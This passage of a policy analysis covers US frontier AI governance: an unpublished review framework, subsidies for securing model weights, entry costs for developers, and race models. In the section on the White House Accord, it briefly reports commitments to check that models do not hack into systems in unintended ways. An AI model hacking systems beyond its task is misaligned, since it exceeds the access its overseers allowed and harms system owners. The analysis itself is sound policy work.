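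**The unpublished framework.** On 2 June Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models before release. Officials finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, had already sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

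Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement de facto licensing. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that a developer that has watched the government shut down Fable 5 can hardly treat the next request as optional. He worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. He repeated the phrase in the legal publication Lawfare on 13 October, when the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

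The administration says the scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal affairs site, points out that the president couldn't have imposed licensing by this order anyway, because it invoked no law that would allow it. Conner's argument, though, is about pressure that doesn't depend on formal power. It is persuasive about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both changed their releases at the government's insistence, but those two cases can't show how officials would treat a developer they had not yet confronted.

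The exclusion of open-source developers may also have an innocent explanation. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing sources who spoke to Axios, reports that the framework covers only closed models. If so, open-source developers did not need a preview of rules that would not apply to them. But a small company with a closed model would be subject to the rules and would learn the requirements later than its larger rivals. It might then discover that it had designed its security or testing around the wrong assumptions.

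Since October the administration has been somewhat more open about the separate White House accord on safety controls, which six companies signed in September. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump put Clayton in charge of an AI task force that is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as the industry. Members of the task force met the six signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Anthropic was among the six, despite its dispute with the Pentagon. The deadlines are public and the same for all six, but companies outside the group had no part in setting them.

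Congress may demand more. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming leaders have promised, among many other things, to investigate the industry's ties to the White House.

### Whether published rules would be enough

Most critics of these episodes accept that the government has a proper role in security, but they want it to follow rules that companies can read in advance. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, distinguishes a governance process with published thresholds and fixed deadlines from discretion based on relationships. She answers the claim that security requires secrecy with an example from export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and chip performance levels at which its rules applied, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

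A security subsidy could work the same way. A law might open it to any developer that plans to train above a stated amount of computing power, give officials 90 days to decide, and require written reasons for a refusal. A rejected company could appeal to a court. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to set the process for restricting models, because a president can undo executive rules as easily as make them. The same argument applies to subsidies.

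Rules of this kind would make it harder to reject a company for its politics or its terms of use, but they would not create more cleared testers. If eight developers qualify for three places, the law also needs a way to choose among them. A queue favours companies that knew about the scheme early, an auction favours the richest companies, and a score favours companies that do well on whatever officials decide to measure. Reserving one place in three for a company that has not yet trained a frontier model would protect newcomers most directly, but it would leave an established developer with a more dangerous model waiting.

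Published rules work best for help that many companies can share, such as a security standard or a tested server design, because officials do not have to ration it. The fear that the state would choose champions applies mostly to staff, testers and secure buildings, which are scarce. It should weaken as the government trains more people and builds more sites.

### The case for backing a few companies

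Some people would welcome national champions. They argue that if only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, a government wastes scarce specialists by spreading them thinly. In the earlier illustration, each developer needs 20 testers, so 60 testers are enough for three developers, but eight developers would get only seven or eight each. That could leave all eight with partial protection that a state can defeat. Thieves also have fewer targets when fewer companies hold frontier models.

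There is also an economic case. In 1985 James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed how a subsidy can help a domestic company against a foreign one in an industry with room for few producers. Suppose a company would earn 100 if it had a market to itself, but two companies would each lose 5. If a government promises its own company 10 to enter, that company will profit whether or not the foreign one enters. Knowing this, the foreign company stays out, and the domestic one earns 100 at a cost to taxpayers of 10.

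The result changes if the foreign government makes the same promise. Both companies then enter, each loses 5 before the subsidy, and each country's taxpayers pay 10 without keeping the rival out. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed a year later that the best policy can be a tax instead of a subsidy when companies compete on price rather than output. China already supports its AI companies, so an American government could not count on a Chinese rival staying out.

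National champions have a mixed record. European governments financed Airbus from 1970, and it became a lasting competitor to Boeing. France created a computer company in 1966 to reduce its dependence on American machines, but merged it with an American-controlled rival about ten years later. French officials had to choose the company before they could know whether it would succeed, and officials choosing AI developers would face the same difficulty.

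Evidence from China suggests that how a government distributes its support matters as much as whether it gives any. Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied medium and large Chinese manufacturers between 1998 and 2007, and reported in 2015 that subsidies were associated with faster productivity growth when the government gave them to more competitive industries or spread them more evenly among companies. Most of those manufacturers made ordinary goods that a foreign intelligence service had little reason to steal, so the finding can't be used to estimate how many frontier models a government can protect. But it is evidence against giving one company all the help when the government has enough for three.

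## Whether security costs are what keep new developers out

In the earlier example of companies sharing a revenue of 110, a security subsidy made room for another developer when security was expensive, but not when it was cheap. To judge which case is closer to reality, we need estimates of what state-grade security costs and what everything else costs, and a reason why a newcomer would have to pay for the security at all.

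### How many developers a market can hold

That example divided the industry's revenue by what each developer has to spend. Call the revenue *V*, each developer's spending on chips, staff and data *F*, and its spending on security *S*. The number of developers, *n*, then settles near:

n = V/(F + S)

Suppose *V* is 60 and *F* is 10. If *S* is 1, there is room for 5.45 developers, which rounds down to five. If the government pays for everyone's security, there is room for six. If *S* is 10, the same policy raises the number from three to six.

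A full subsidy multiplies the number of developers the market can support by 1 + *S*/*F*, so the ratio of the two costs matters more than how much security costs. If *V*, *F* and *S* were all ten times larger, the subsidy would bring in the same number of developers but cost ten times as much.

Rounding exaggerates the effect of the small subsidy here. If *V* were 58 instead of 60, there would be room for 5.3 developers when *S* is 1 and 5.8 when the government pays. Both round down to five, so the subsidy would add no developers.

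The formula also assumes that extra rivals only divide the market, but in practice they also push prices down. In the textbook Cournot model, where companies choose how much to sell and the price follows, each company's profit before fixed costs is inversely proportional to the square of *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of companies. If three companies could just cover fixed costs of 20 each, cutting those costs to 10 would make room for a fourth but not a fifth. The simple formula gives six, so it probably overstates what a subsidy can do.

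Security can also slow research, and a government can't easily compensate for that. If the rules slow a developer by a fifth, it needs a quarter more time to do the same work, and perhaps a quarter more money, which would raise *F* from 10 to 12.5. With a security bill of 2 on top of that, there is room for 4.1 developers. If the government pays the bill, there is room for 4.8, which is still not enough for a fifth developer.

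### What state-grade security would cost

There appears to be no reliable published estimate of the cost of SL4 or SL5. The most direct figure comes from Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI misuse. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, and warned that the estimate was not well calibrated.

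If security takes a third of the budget and everything else takes two-thirds, *S*/*F* is 0.5, and a subsidy in the example would raise the number of developers from four to six. But the one-third figure is a guess about 2024 budgets, and guards and shielded rooms don't become more expensive just because training does. If *F* had since grown 2.4 times a year, roughly the long-run trend for training costs, and *S* had stayed the same, *S*/*F* would have fallen below 0.1 within two years.

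Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need tens of billions of dollars, but that figure can't serve as *S* because it covers whole data centres, which are expensive even without SL5 security. In August 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia put the cost of one gigawatt of AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, including chips. The relevant cost for entry is the extra cost of securing such a site, which Nevo does not estimate separately.

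In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic expected that guarding against criminals and most insiders would take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing several leading models. Together, these figures suggest a security payroll of about 1.5 to 5 per cent of development costs, before any spending on equipment. Guarding against a capable state would cost more, but nobody has shown how much more.

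*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Most respondents thought companies would need government help to reach SL5, and there was some agreement that it would take more than six months even as a top government priority. Dean forecasts about 12 months to get there from SL3. The polls and forecast support RAND's view that money alone may not be enough to reach SL5, but they don't show how much it would cost.

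How much security would slow research is just as uncertain, although the causes are clearer. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes researchers waiting for approval before they run an experiment or use a new tool. They couldn't take large amounts of data out of an experiment, in case it revealed the weights, and they would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. Limits on using the newest models for their own work would slow them more as those models got better at research. The company might also have to rewrite much of the outside software it uses, and the new versions could contain more undiscovered flaws because fewer people would have used them.

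At least one leading developer, Google DeepMind, takes this cost seriously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, reproduces parts of the company's policy, which recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research but adds that the whole field must adopt it. For models that could manipulate people, the policy cites "substantial costs to innovation" as a reason for weaker security. Companies have an interest in describing strict security as expensive, but DeepMind's reluctance to adopt SL4 unless others do fits the view that SL4 would slow it down.

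A newcomer's security costs may differ from an established company's. Security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is first built, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, and a new company has no lax security habits to change. The SL5 draft's rule that each weight enclave must fit in one building mostly hurts companies that train across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround, carrying training updates between sites on physical media once a day, which a newcomer with one site would not need.

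Chips are harder for a small buyer. The draft suggests avoiding dependence on the chip makers by running only pre-combined programs that the developer has verified cannot leak data. That takes extra engineering, and a young company has few engineers to spare.

Serving customers securely may be easier than Thiergart and RAND first feared. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites that only run finished models, and its authors think developers could build them now with proven technology. Fixed software and limited connections would restrict what the sites could be used for, so the authors recommend them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company couldn't do its experimental research there.

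### What it costs to compete

Training costs, the other half of the ratio, are easier to estimate. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020. The paper puts training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and those for late 2027 at $1 billion to $3 billion per model. These last figures rest partly on a consultancy's projections.

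A final training run is only part of *F*. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work outside the final runs of released models. Staff are expensive too. In 2025 Meta offered a few researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, according to press reports.

The largest companies spend far more. Alphabet reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, and Meta about $72 billion. Much of that served advertising and cloud customers, so a newcomer would not have to spend as much, but some of its rivals can afford to.

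Smaller developers have come fairly close to the frontier for much less money. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. In 2024, Z.ai spent about 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) on research and development, and MiniMax spent about $190 million.

Suppose state-grade security cost every developer $500 million a year, the illustrative figure used earlier. The ratio would then vary enormously.

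| Developer | Annual spending taken as *F* | *S*/*F* if *S* is $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, research computing only | About $5 billion | 0.1 |
| Z.ai, 2024, all research and development | About $300 million | 1.7 |
| MiniMax, 2024, all research and development | About $190 million | 2.6 |

The subsidy would make room for about a tenth more competitors among companies that spend like OpenAI, but it could decide whether companies that spend like Z.ai survive. This comparison exaggerates the burden on small companies, since a company with fewer sites and staff has less to protect. Companies that spend as little as Z.ai also tend to stay some months behind the leaders, so a thief gains less by stealing from them.

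Matching an older model costs much less than building a frontier one. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, by 2026 a developer could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. Security spending that is trivial for a frontier developer could therefore exceed the whole cost of training an older model, and it would make little sense for a government to require SL5 for such a model.

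### What the law requires

None of this matters for entry if a newcomer can leave *S* out, and for now it mostly can. No law in force in the European Union, California or New York requires state-grade security, and Illinois does not seem to require it either.

The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. By default, this category includes models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. It covers companies from any country that place such models on the EU market.

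The law does not define "adequate", but developers can follow the EU Code of Practice for guidance. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code as voluntary but extensive in its cybersecurity measures. A company that signs the code sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects given what its models can do. A regulator could argue that the last group includes foreign intelligence services, but the code does not name SL4 or SL5. An earlier draft had set SL3 as the minimum. Many newcomers avoid the commitment altogether because the code exempts models less capable than one anybody can download.

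California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights, but each company chooses its own level of protection. A newcomer with little revenue doesn't have to publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar after late amendments.

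In a June proposal analysed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI groups Illinois's SB 315 with the other two as recent or pending state laws that share common requirements. If that description is right, SB 315 also leaves the level of security to the developer. OpenAI wants Congress to make these requirements federal law, including protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, but it doesn't specify a level of security either.

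Khan sees a different obstacle in the proposal's audits and government evaluations, which would add to a startup's cost of entering the frontier tier. The effect would depend on an undefined threshold and on who pays. A subsidy limited to guarding weights would not cover the audits or evaluations.

Beyond these laws, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and most such efforts remained voluntary, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Established companies also skip much of *S*. Ladish in 2024 and Thiergart in 2025 each guessed that most leading developers were around SL2 or SL3.

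Weaker expectations may even help newcomers. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt modelled an established AI company that risks its reputation if its model is unsafe and a new company that faces less scrutiny. They found that the new company could enter with much less data than the established one had needed. Their analysis covers unsafe model behaviour, not the theft of weights, but a company with less to lose from a breach could gain in the same way.

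Binding rules could reverse this. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single AI provider that sells to competing businesses, and finds that a strict minimum safety level cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice and leaves out catastrophes, but supporters of a subsidy fear that security requirements could push developers out in the same way. That would take a stricter requirement than any in today's laws.

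Some newcomers would pay for strong security even if no law required it, perhaps to win classified government work or a bank's business. A subsidy would save them money, and a few might enter only because of it. There are probably not many such newcomers, since a company that can't yet afford to train a competitive model has little to offer a government or a bank.

A government-run data centre is different because it would also provide computing power, which is part of *F*. In the example with *V* at 60, suppose newcomers spend nothing on state-grade security and free use of a secure site cuts *F* from 10 to 8. The market then has room for seven developers instead of six. The extra developer can enter because computing is cheaper, so free use of an ordinary data centre without the added security would have the same effect.

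### Companies that got in, and companies that gave up

Recent entrants suggest that security has not been the main barrier. Moonshot, a Beijing startup founded in 2023, released Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model that anyone could download, in July 2025. In November, CNBC reported that its successor had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's chief executive said the figure was not official and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it went on research and experiments.

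Xiaomi, better known for phones, published its first MiMo model in April 2025 and one with 309 billion weights in December. It had said it would spend around $1 billion on AI that year, about a quarter of its research budget of more than 30 billion yuan, though this included AI for its phones and cars.

The French company Mistral, also founded in 2023, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and published Mistral Large 3 in December. It has signed the EU code, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul it and other companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights. Neither commitment amounts to a claim that Mistral can stop a state from stealing its weights, and Moonshot and Xiaomi are not known to make that claim either.

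These three companies are an imperfect test because they published the weights of their main models, so they had little reason to guard them for long. Developers like them also trail the best closed models by some months. Their success shows that a company can get near the frontier without paying for state-grade security, but it is weaker evidence about a company that wants to lead and keep its model private.

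Elon Musk's xAI is a better test. It started in 2023, kept the weights of its newest models private, and in July 2025 released Grok 4, which scored at or near the top of several public benchmarks. Bloomberg had reported a month earlier that the company was spending about $1 billion a month. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI claimed enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker, which is roughly SL3. It reached the frontier in about two years with heavy spending on computing and without claiming SL4.

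The companies that gave up are also informative, because successful entrants can't show what stopped the others. Adept, an American startup, stopped building its own foundation models in 2024, when Amazon hired its founders. It said that continuing would have required significant attention to fundraising. Character.AI gave up training large models the same year, and its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that frontier training had become "insanely expensive". The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that export bans on advanced chips were.

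None of the three named security, which is unsurprising because nobody had to buy much of it. Their accounts therefore can't show how a strict requirement would have affected them, but they do suggest that a security subsidy would not have saved Adept or Character.AI under the rules of the time.

### What certification costs small defence contractors

Governments rarely estimate what a security requirement costs companies, but the US has done so for its defence contractors. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), contractors must show that they protect sensitive military information to win certain contracts. The Pentagon began adding the requirement to new contracts in November 2025 and planned to phase it in over three years.

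There are three levels, and Level 2 covers most companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment and the yearly paperwork for Level 2 would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, almost as much as the estimate of about $118,000 for a larger one. The estimate leaves out the cost of the protections themselves, because earlier contract rules already required them.

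Level 3 is meant to resist state hackers, though its requirements are far weaker than SL5's. The Pentagon expected fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 221,000 companies in the scheme to need it. It estimated engineering costs of $2.7 million initially and $490,000 a year thereafter for a small company, and $21.1 million initially and $4.1 million a year thereafter for a larger one.

The cost of an assessment hardly depends on a company's size, which supports the worry that rules favour large companies. But the engineering cost is about eight times as high for larger companies, so applying one bill of $500 million to every AI developer, as in the table above, probably overstates the burden on small ones. Even so, the smaller company's $2.7 million is more than a quarter of a year's revenue for a contractor that earns $10 million, while the larger company's $21.1 million would be about 2 per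 cent of a $1 billion AI budget.

Many small companies warned during the rule-making that they might leave defence work, but there seems to be no reliable count of how many have left because of CMMC. The US Government Accountability Office found that the number of small businesses winning defence contracts fell by 43 per cent between 2011 and 2020, while the money going to small businesses rose. Most of that decline came before the Pentagon's current security rules took effect at the end of 2017, and all of it before CMMC appeared in contracts. Security costs may have contributed in the last few years of that period, but they can't explain the overall trend.

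A contractor that finds certification too expensive can drop its military customers and keep its civilian ones. AI developers would not have that option if a security requirement applied to all frontier training, so even an accurate count of contractors leaving defence work would be a poor guide to how many developers would stop training frontier models.

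## How the answer depends on the alternative and on the conditions attached

Much of the disagreement arises because people compare subsidies with different alternatives without saying which. Today's rules let a newcomer skip state-grade security, so subsidizing it would attract few extra developers. If strict security were required, the same subsidy could determine which companies survive. Anyone who prefers a single project will think there are too many developers in either case.

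### Five arrangements

The earlier entry model gives rough numbers. As before, the industry earns 60 and each developer spends 10 on everything except security. State-grade security is assumed to cost 5, which matches Ladish's guess that it would take a third of a developer's budget. Every entry in the table is an inference, and the developer counts are only illustrative.

| Arrangement | Developers | Protection of each | Pressure to race | Concentration of power |
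|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither requirement nor subsidy | 6 | Weak and uneven | High | Limited by rivalry among companies that can afford computing |
| Requirement alone | 4 | Strong, if developers can reach it without help | Somewhat lower | Higher, since the richest companies remain |
| Subsidy alone | 6 | Strong where developers accept help, weak elsewhere | High | Depends on whom officials help |
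| Requirement and subsidy | 6, or 4 if security slows research | Strong | High, though security delays everyone | Several companies, all dependent on the state |
| Single project | 1 | Probably the strongest, but the target is more tempting | None between companies, uncertain with China | Highest |

With neither policy, there is room for six developers because none has to pay for state-grade security. This is close to the American position in late 2026. Competition in this case both speeds up development and weakens protection. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier developers who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by the wish not to slow down.

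A requirement alone raises each developer's costs to 15, which leaves room for four developers. In the version Mitch and colleagues sketch, a new institute in the Commerce Department would sort developers into tiers by risk, inspect their sites and suspend the operations of those that broke the rules. They expect this approach to achieve the best compliance of their four. But if RAND is right that developers probably need the government's help to reach SL5, a law that required SL5 without offering help might stop even the richest companies from training. Officials would more likely postpone the deadline, which would leave protection weaker than the law implied.

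A subsidy alone leaves the number of frontier developers at six, since it covers security costs that developers could already avoid. The government also can't demand much in return. Mitch and colleagues see this problem in a scheme to authorise developers to sell to federal agencies, where very strict standards could discourage companies from joining.

With both policies, every developer has to be protected and none has to pay for it, so there is room for six again. This assumes that security costs only money. If security also slows research enough to raise a developer's other costs from 10 to 12.5, there is room for four developers with the subsidy and three without it. A country that adopted both policies could therefore end up with fewer developers than it had with neither. Each developer would also depend heavily on the state, because one that lost the state's help might no longer be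 able to train legally.

A single project would end the race between companies, although Davidson and Hadshar note in their Forethought note that teams inside it might still race one another. They also warn that a project founded to beat China could find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. Another way they suggest to stop one developer from getting too far ahead is to make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. That would spread power among more companies, but each sale would also add a company that holds the weights.

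### How the starting point changes the result

Whether subsidized security raises or lowers the risk of theft can depend on the alternative. In an invented example, six developers each have a 20 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a year under weak protection, and a 5 per cent chance under strong protection. Half of them accept help when no law requires protection. The thefts are assumed to be independent.

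| Change | Developers | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| From neither policy to a subsidy alone | 6 to 6 | 74% to 56% |
| From neither policy to both | 6 to 6 | 74% to 26% |
| From a requirement alone to both | 4 to 6 | 19% to 26% |
| From a single project to both | 1 to 6 | 5% to 26% |

On these numbers, someone who cared only about preventing theft should support a subsidy under today's rules but oppose adding one to a requirement that developers could meet without help. Someone who cared only about keeping the frontier open would gain nothing from a subsidy today but would strongly favor one once the requirement took effect.

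The right comparison also depends on what legislators do during the several years it would take to build SL5. If there were a one-in-four chance that they would impose a strict requirement by then, and the subsidy would save two developers in that case and add none otherwise, it would add half a developer on average. But the two policies may be linked, because legislators who fear shutting out small companies might accept a requirement only if the government helped pay for it. The subsidy's main effect would then be to make the requirement possible, and the fair comparison would be between having both policies and having neither.

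### What a model of cheaper computing finds

Government help can change how existing developers behave, as well as how many developers there are. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this effect for subsidies that make computing cheaper, focusing on the "safety tax", the extra cost of making a system safe.

In their model, each developer buys computing at a price *r* and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance of all developers. A winner earns 1 if nobody causes a disaster, losers earn nothing, and a disaster costs each developer *d*. Performance *p* and safety *s* depend on the computing spent on each, *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ:

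p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at safety and at performance, while α and β measure how quickly each improves with more computing. The safety tax is θ, and when it is high, a more capable model is much harder to keep safe.

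If two developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If cheap computing leads a developer to double its spending on both performance and safety, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). They fall by 29 per cent if θ is 2 and rise by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off is probably more likely. They also cite experiments in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which suggests a weaker trade-off. However, harmless answers from a chatbot are a poor proxy for avoiding a catastrophe.

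A large enough subsidy to only one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop chasing performance and spend its subsidized computing on safety. This supports backing a national champion only if the subsidy is large enough, because a smaller one can increase the danger. The result also requires that the developer want performance only in order to win. A company that valued more capable models for their own sake would have reason to keep pursuing performance, and so, presumably, would one with a well-funded foreign rival.

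When the government can't afford such a large subsidy, the outcome depends on which developer it helps. In one example, a developer is twice as productive as its rival at improving performance, and a subsidy halves the price of computing for whoever receives it. If the safety tax is moderately high, the best policy is to help only the more productive developer, because its larger lead lets it spend more on safety. If the tax is higher still, it is best to help neither. If the tax is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the more productive one is worse than helping its rival, because the rival would otherwise fall further behind and neglect safety.

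Whether helping the more cautious developer is safer depends on what caution means. Jensen and colleagues first define it as believing that safety is hard to achieve. Under that definition, the cautious developer is the better one to help if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer is sufficiently overconfident. When the two developers' beliefs are closer, helping the cautious one can be worse.

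Caution can also mean expecting a disaster to do more harm. Helping the less cautious developer is then often better. If the cautious one gets the money, its less cautious rival cuts safety to keep up. If the less cautious one gets it, that developer is under less pressure, and the cautious one gives up less safety to compete. A government that gave security money to the company with the best safety reputation could therefore make the race more dangerous, at least if the money ended up paying for computing.

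These claims come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of inputs and checking that each claim held, so they are patterns in the results and not mathematical proofs. Most of the analysis covers two developers.

### Why security is different

The model's biggest limitation here is that developers can't enter or leave the race, so it can't show whether a subsidy would bring in more of them. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding entry and exit in later work.

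Security is also largely a fixed cost, whereas the model changes the price of each extra unit of computing. A fixed grant for guards and shielded rooms would raise a developer's payoff by the same amount whatever the developer did, so in the model it would change neither performance nor safety. It could change only the decision to take part, which the model leaves out. The model also defines safety as a developer's own system causing no disaster, so it omits the main benefit of a security subsidy, which is less theft.

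Real developers often have limited cash, so a grant for guards can free up money for chips, and to that extent the model is a useful warning. But strict security also slows research, which counteracts the effect of the extra chips. The model fits a government data centre with free computing much better than it fits free background checks.

### Conditions on the help

A government could try to protect developers without speeding them up by attaching conditions to its help. The simplest condition is that the help covers security but not computing. Officials could enforce this by providing testers and vetting instead of cash. In a government data centre, tenants could pay the market price for computing while the state paid only the extra cost of securing the site.

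Even a subsidy restricted to security would free money for AI development if it replaced spending that a developer had already planned. A company that had set aside $500 million for security could accept $500 million worth of help and spend its own money on chips. The government could pay only for protection beyond what each company already had, but this would reward companies that had neglected security and encourage others to delay improvements.

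**Limiting help to existing developers** would mainly affect newcomers. Suppose the law covers only the four companies that had trained a model above a stated size by a certain date. A fifth developer could expect a fifth of the industry's revenue, or 12. If the law required it to secure its weights, it would have to spend 15 and would stay out, so the limit would prevent an extra target by protecting the incumbents' market. Without that requirement, it could enter for 10 and leave its weights poorly guarded, and the limit would have added the kind of developer that worries people most.

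**Requiring approval before a much larger training run** would address danger earlier. Davidson and Hadshar suggest in their Forethought note that several projects could avoid a race to the bottom on safety if each needed a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. If this requirement were a condition of a subsidy, it would bind only recipients, though a law could extend it to all developers.

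American proposals mostly intervene later. The voluntary review under the June 2026 executive order comes 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release, but the evaluator could only recommend changes, not block a release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. By the time of either review, the weights already exist, so a thief can steal them and the developer can use the model for its own research.

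An approval rule could fail if developers stayed just below the threshold or improved their methods enough to need less computing. It also needs competent reviewers. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites, and approval before training would have the same problem. When an understaffed office did not respond, the rule would only delay dangerous projects if silence counted as approval, and could stop safe ones if it counted as refusal.

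**A speed limit for recipients** is the most direct attempt to prevent acceleration, but the leading developers could refuse the subsidized security. For the richest companies, it might be worth only about 1 per cent of revenue, so they would have no financial reason to accept if slowing down cost them more than that. A young company with little money might agree, though it probably has less influence on the leaders' pace.

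Companies outside the scheme might speed up. In Gan's model with *N* developers, rivals respond to one developer's slight slowdown by also slowing down only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With three developers the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. Gan assumes that it is exactly three times, so a slight slowdown by one of three developers would have no effect on the others, while with four it would give the other three more reason to speed up. This is why a common rule slows the industry much more than one company's restraint does.

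A speed limit would have more force if the law required SL5 and developers could reach SL5 only with the government's help, because a developer that refused the limit would then have to give up frontier training. But officials could use the same power to impose conditions that had nothing to do with safety. A speed limit also looked politically unlikely in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a May signing of an earlier version of the June order because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

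**Published eligibility rules** would let a newcomer find out what it had to do before spending money. They would bind officials rather than developers, and would not slow anyone down. The federal review framework, by contrast, is secret, and Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the August briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) adds that Congress needs to see the framework while it works on its own rules for frontier AI.

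Published rules can still fail if their criteria are vague, as in South Korea's contest, or if they set a threshold that soon goes out of date. Even with such rules, testers and secure buildings still have to be rationed.

### What the White House Accord could carry

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence already commits leading companies to some of the checks such conditions would need. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

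The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises to do four things:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
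- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee repairs

The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices. They say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it, and that writing the steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

None of the four promises concerns the theft of weights. They mostly cover what a model might do, so a company could keep all of them while storing its weights at SL2. Signatories could extend the outside audits to security fairly easily, and those audits could then show whether a developer had used government help as promised. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. If each company chose its own, officials would have trouble comparing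 the results. Gan also notes that the companies don't have to publish the results.

The accord would be a weak basis for the other conditions. It sets no penalties, offers no help that the government could withdraw from a company that broke its promises, and doesn't require anyone's approval before training. If officials used the signatories' standards to decide who could receive a subsidy, six established companies would be setting entry conditions for their future rivals.

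Its audits might still make development safer. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing that every developer uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. The developers also race harder, shifting computing from customers to capability research, whose share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Congress could make the four promises binding, but each company would still decide how fast to develop its AI.
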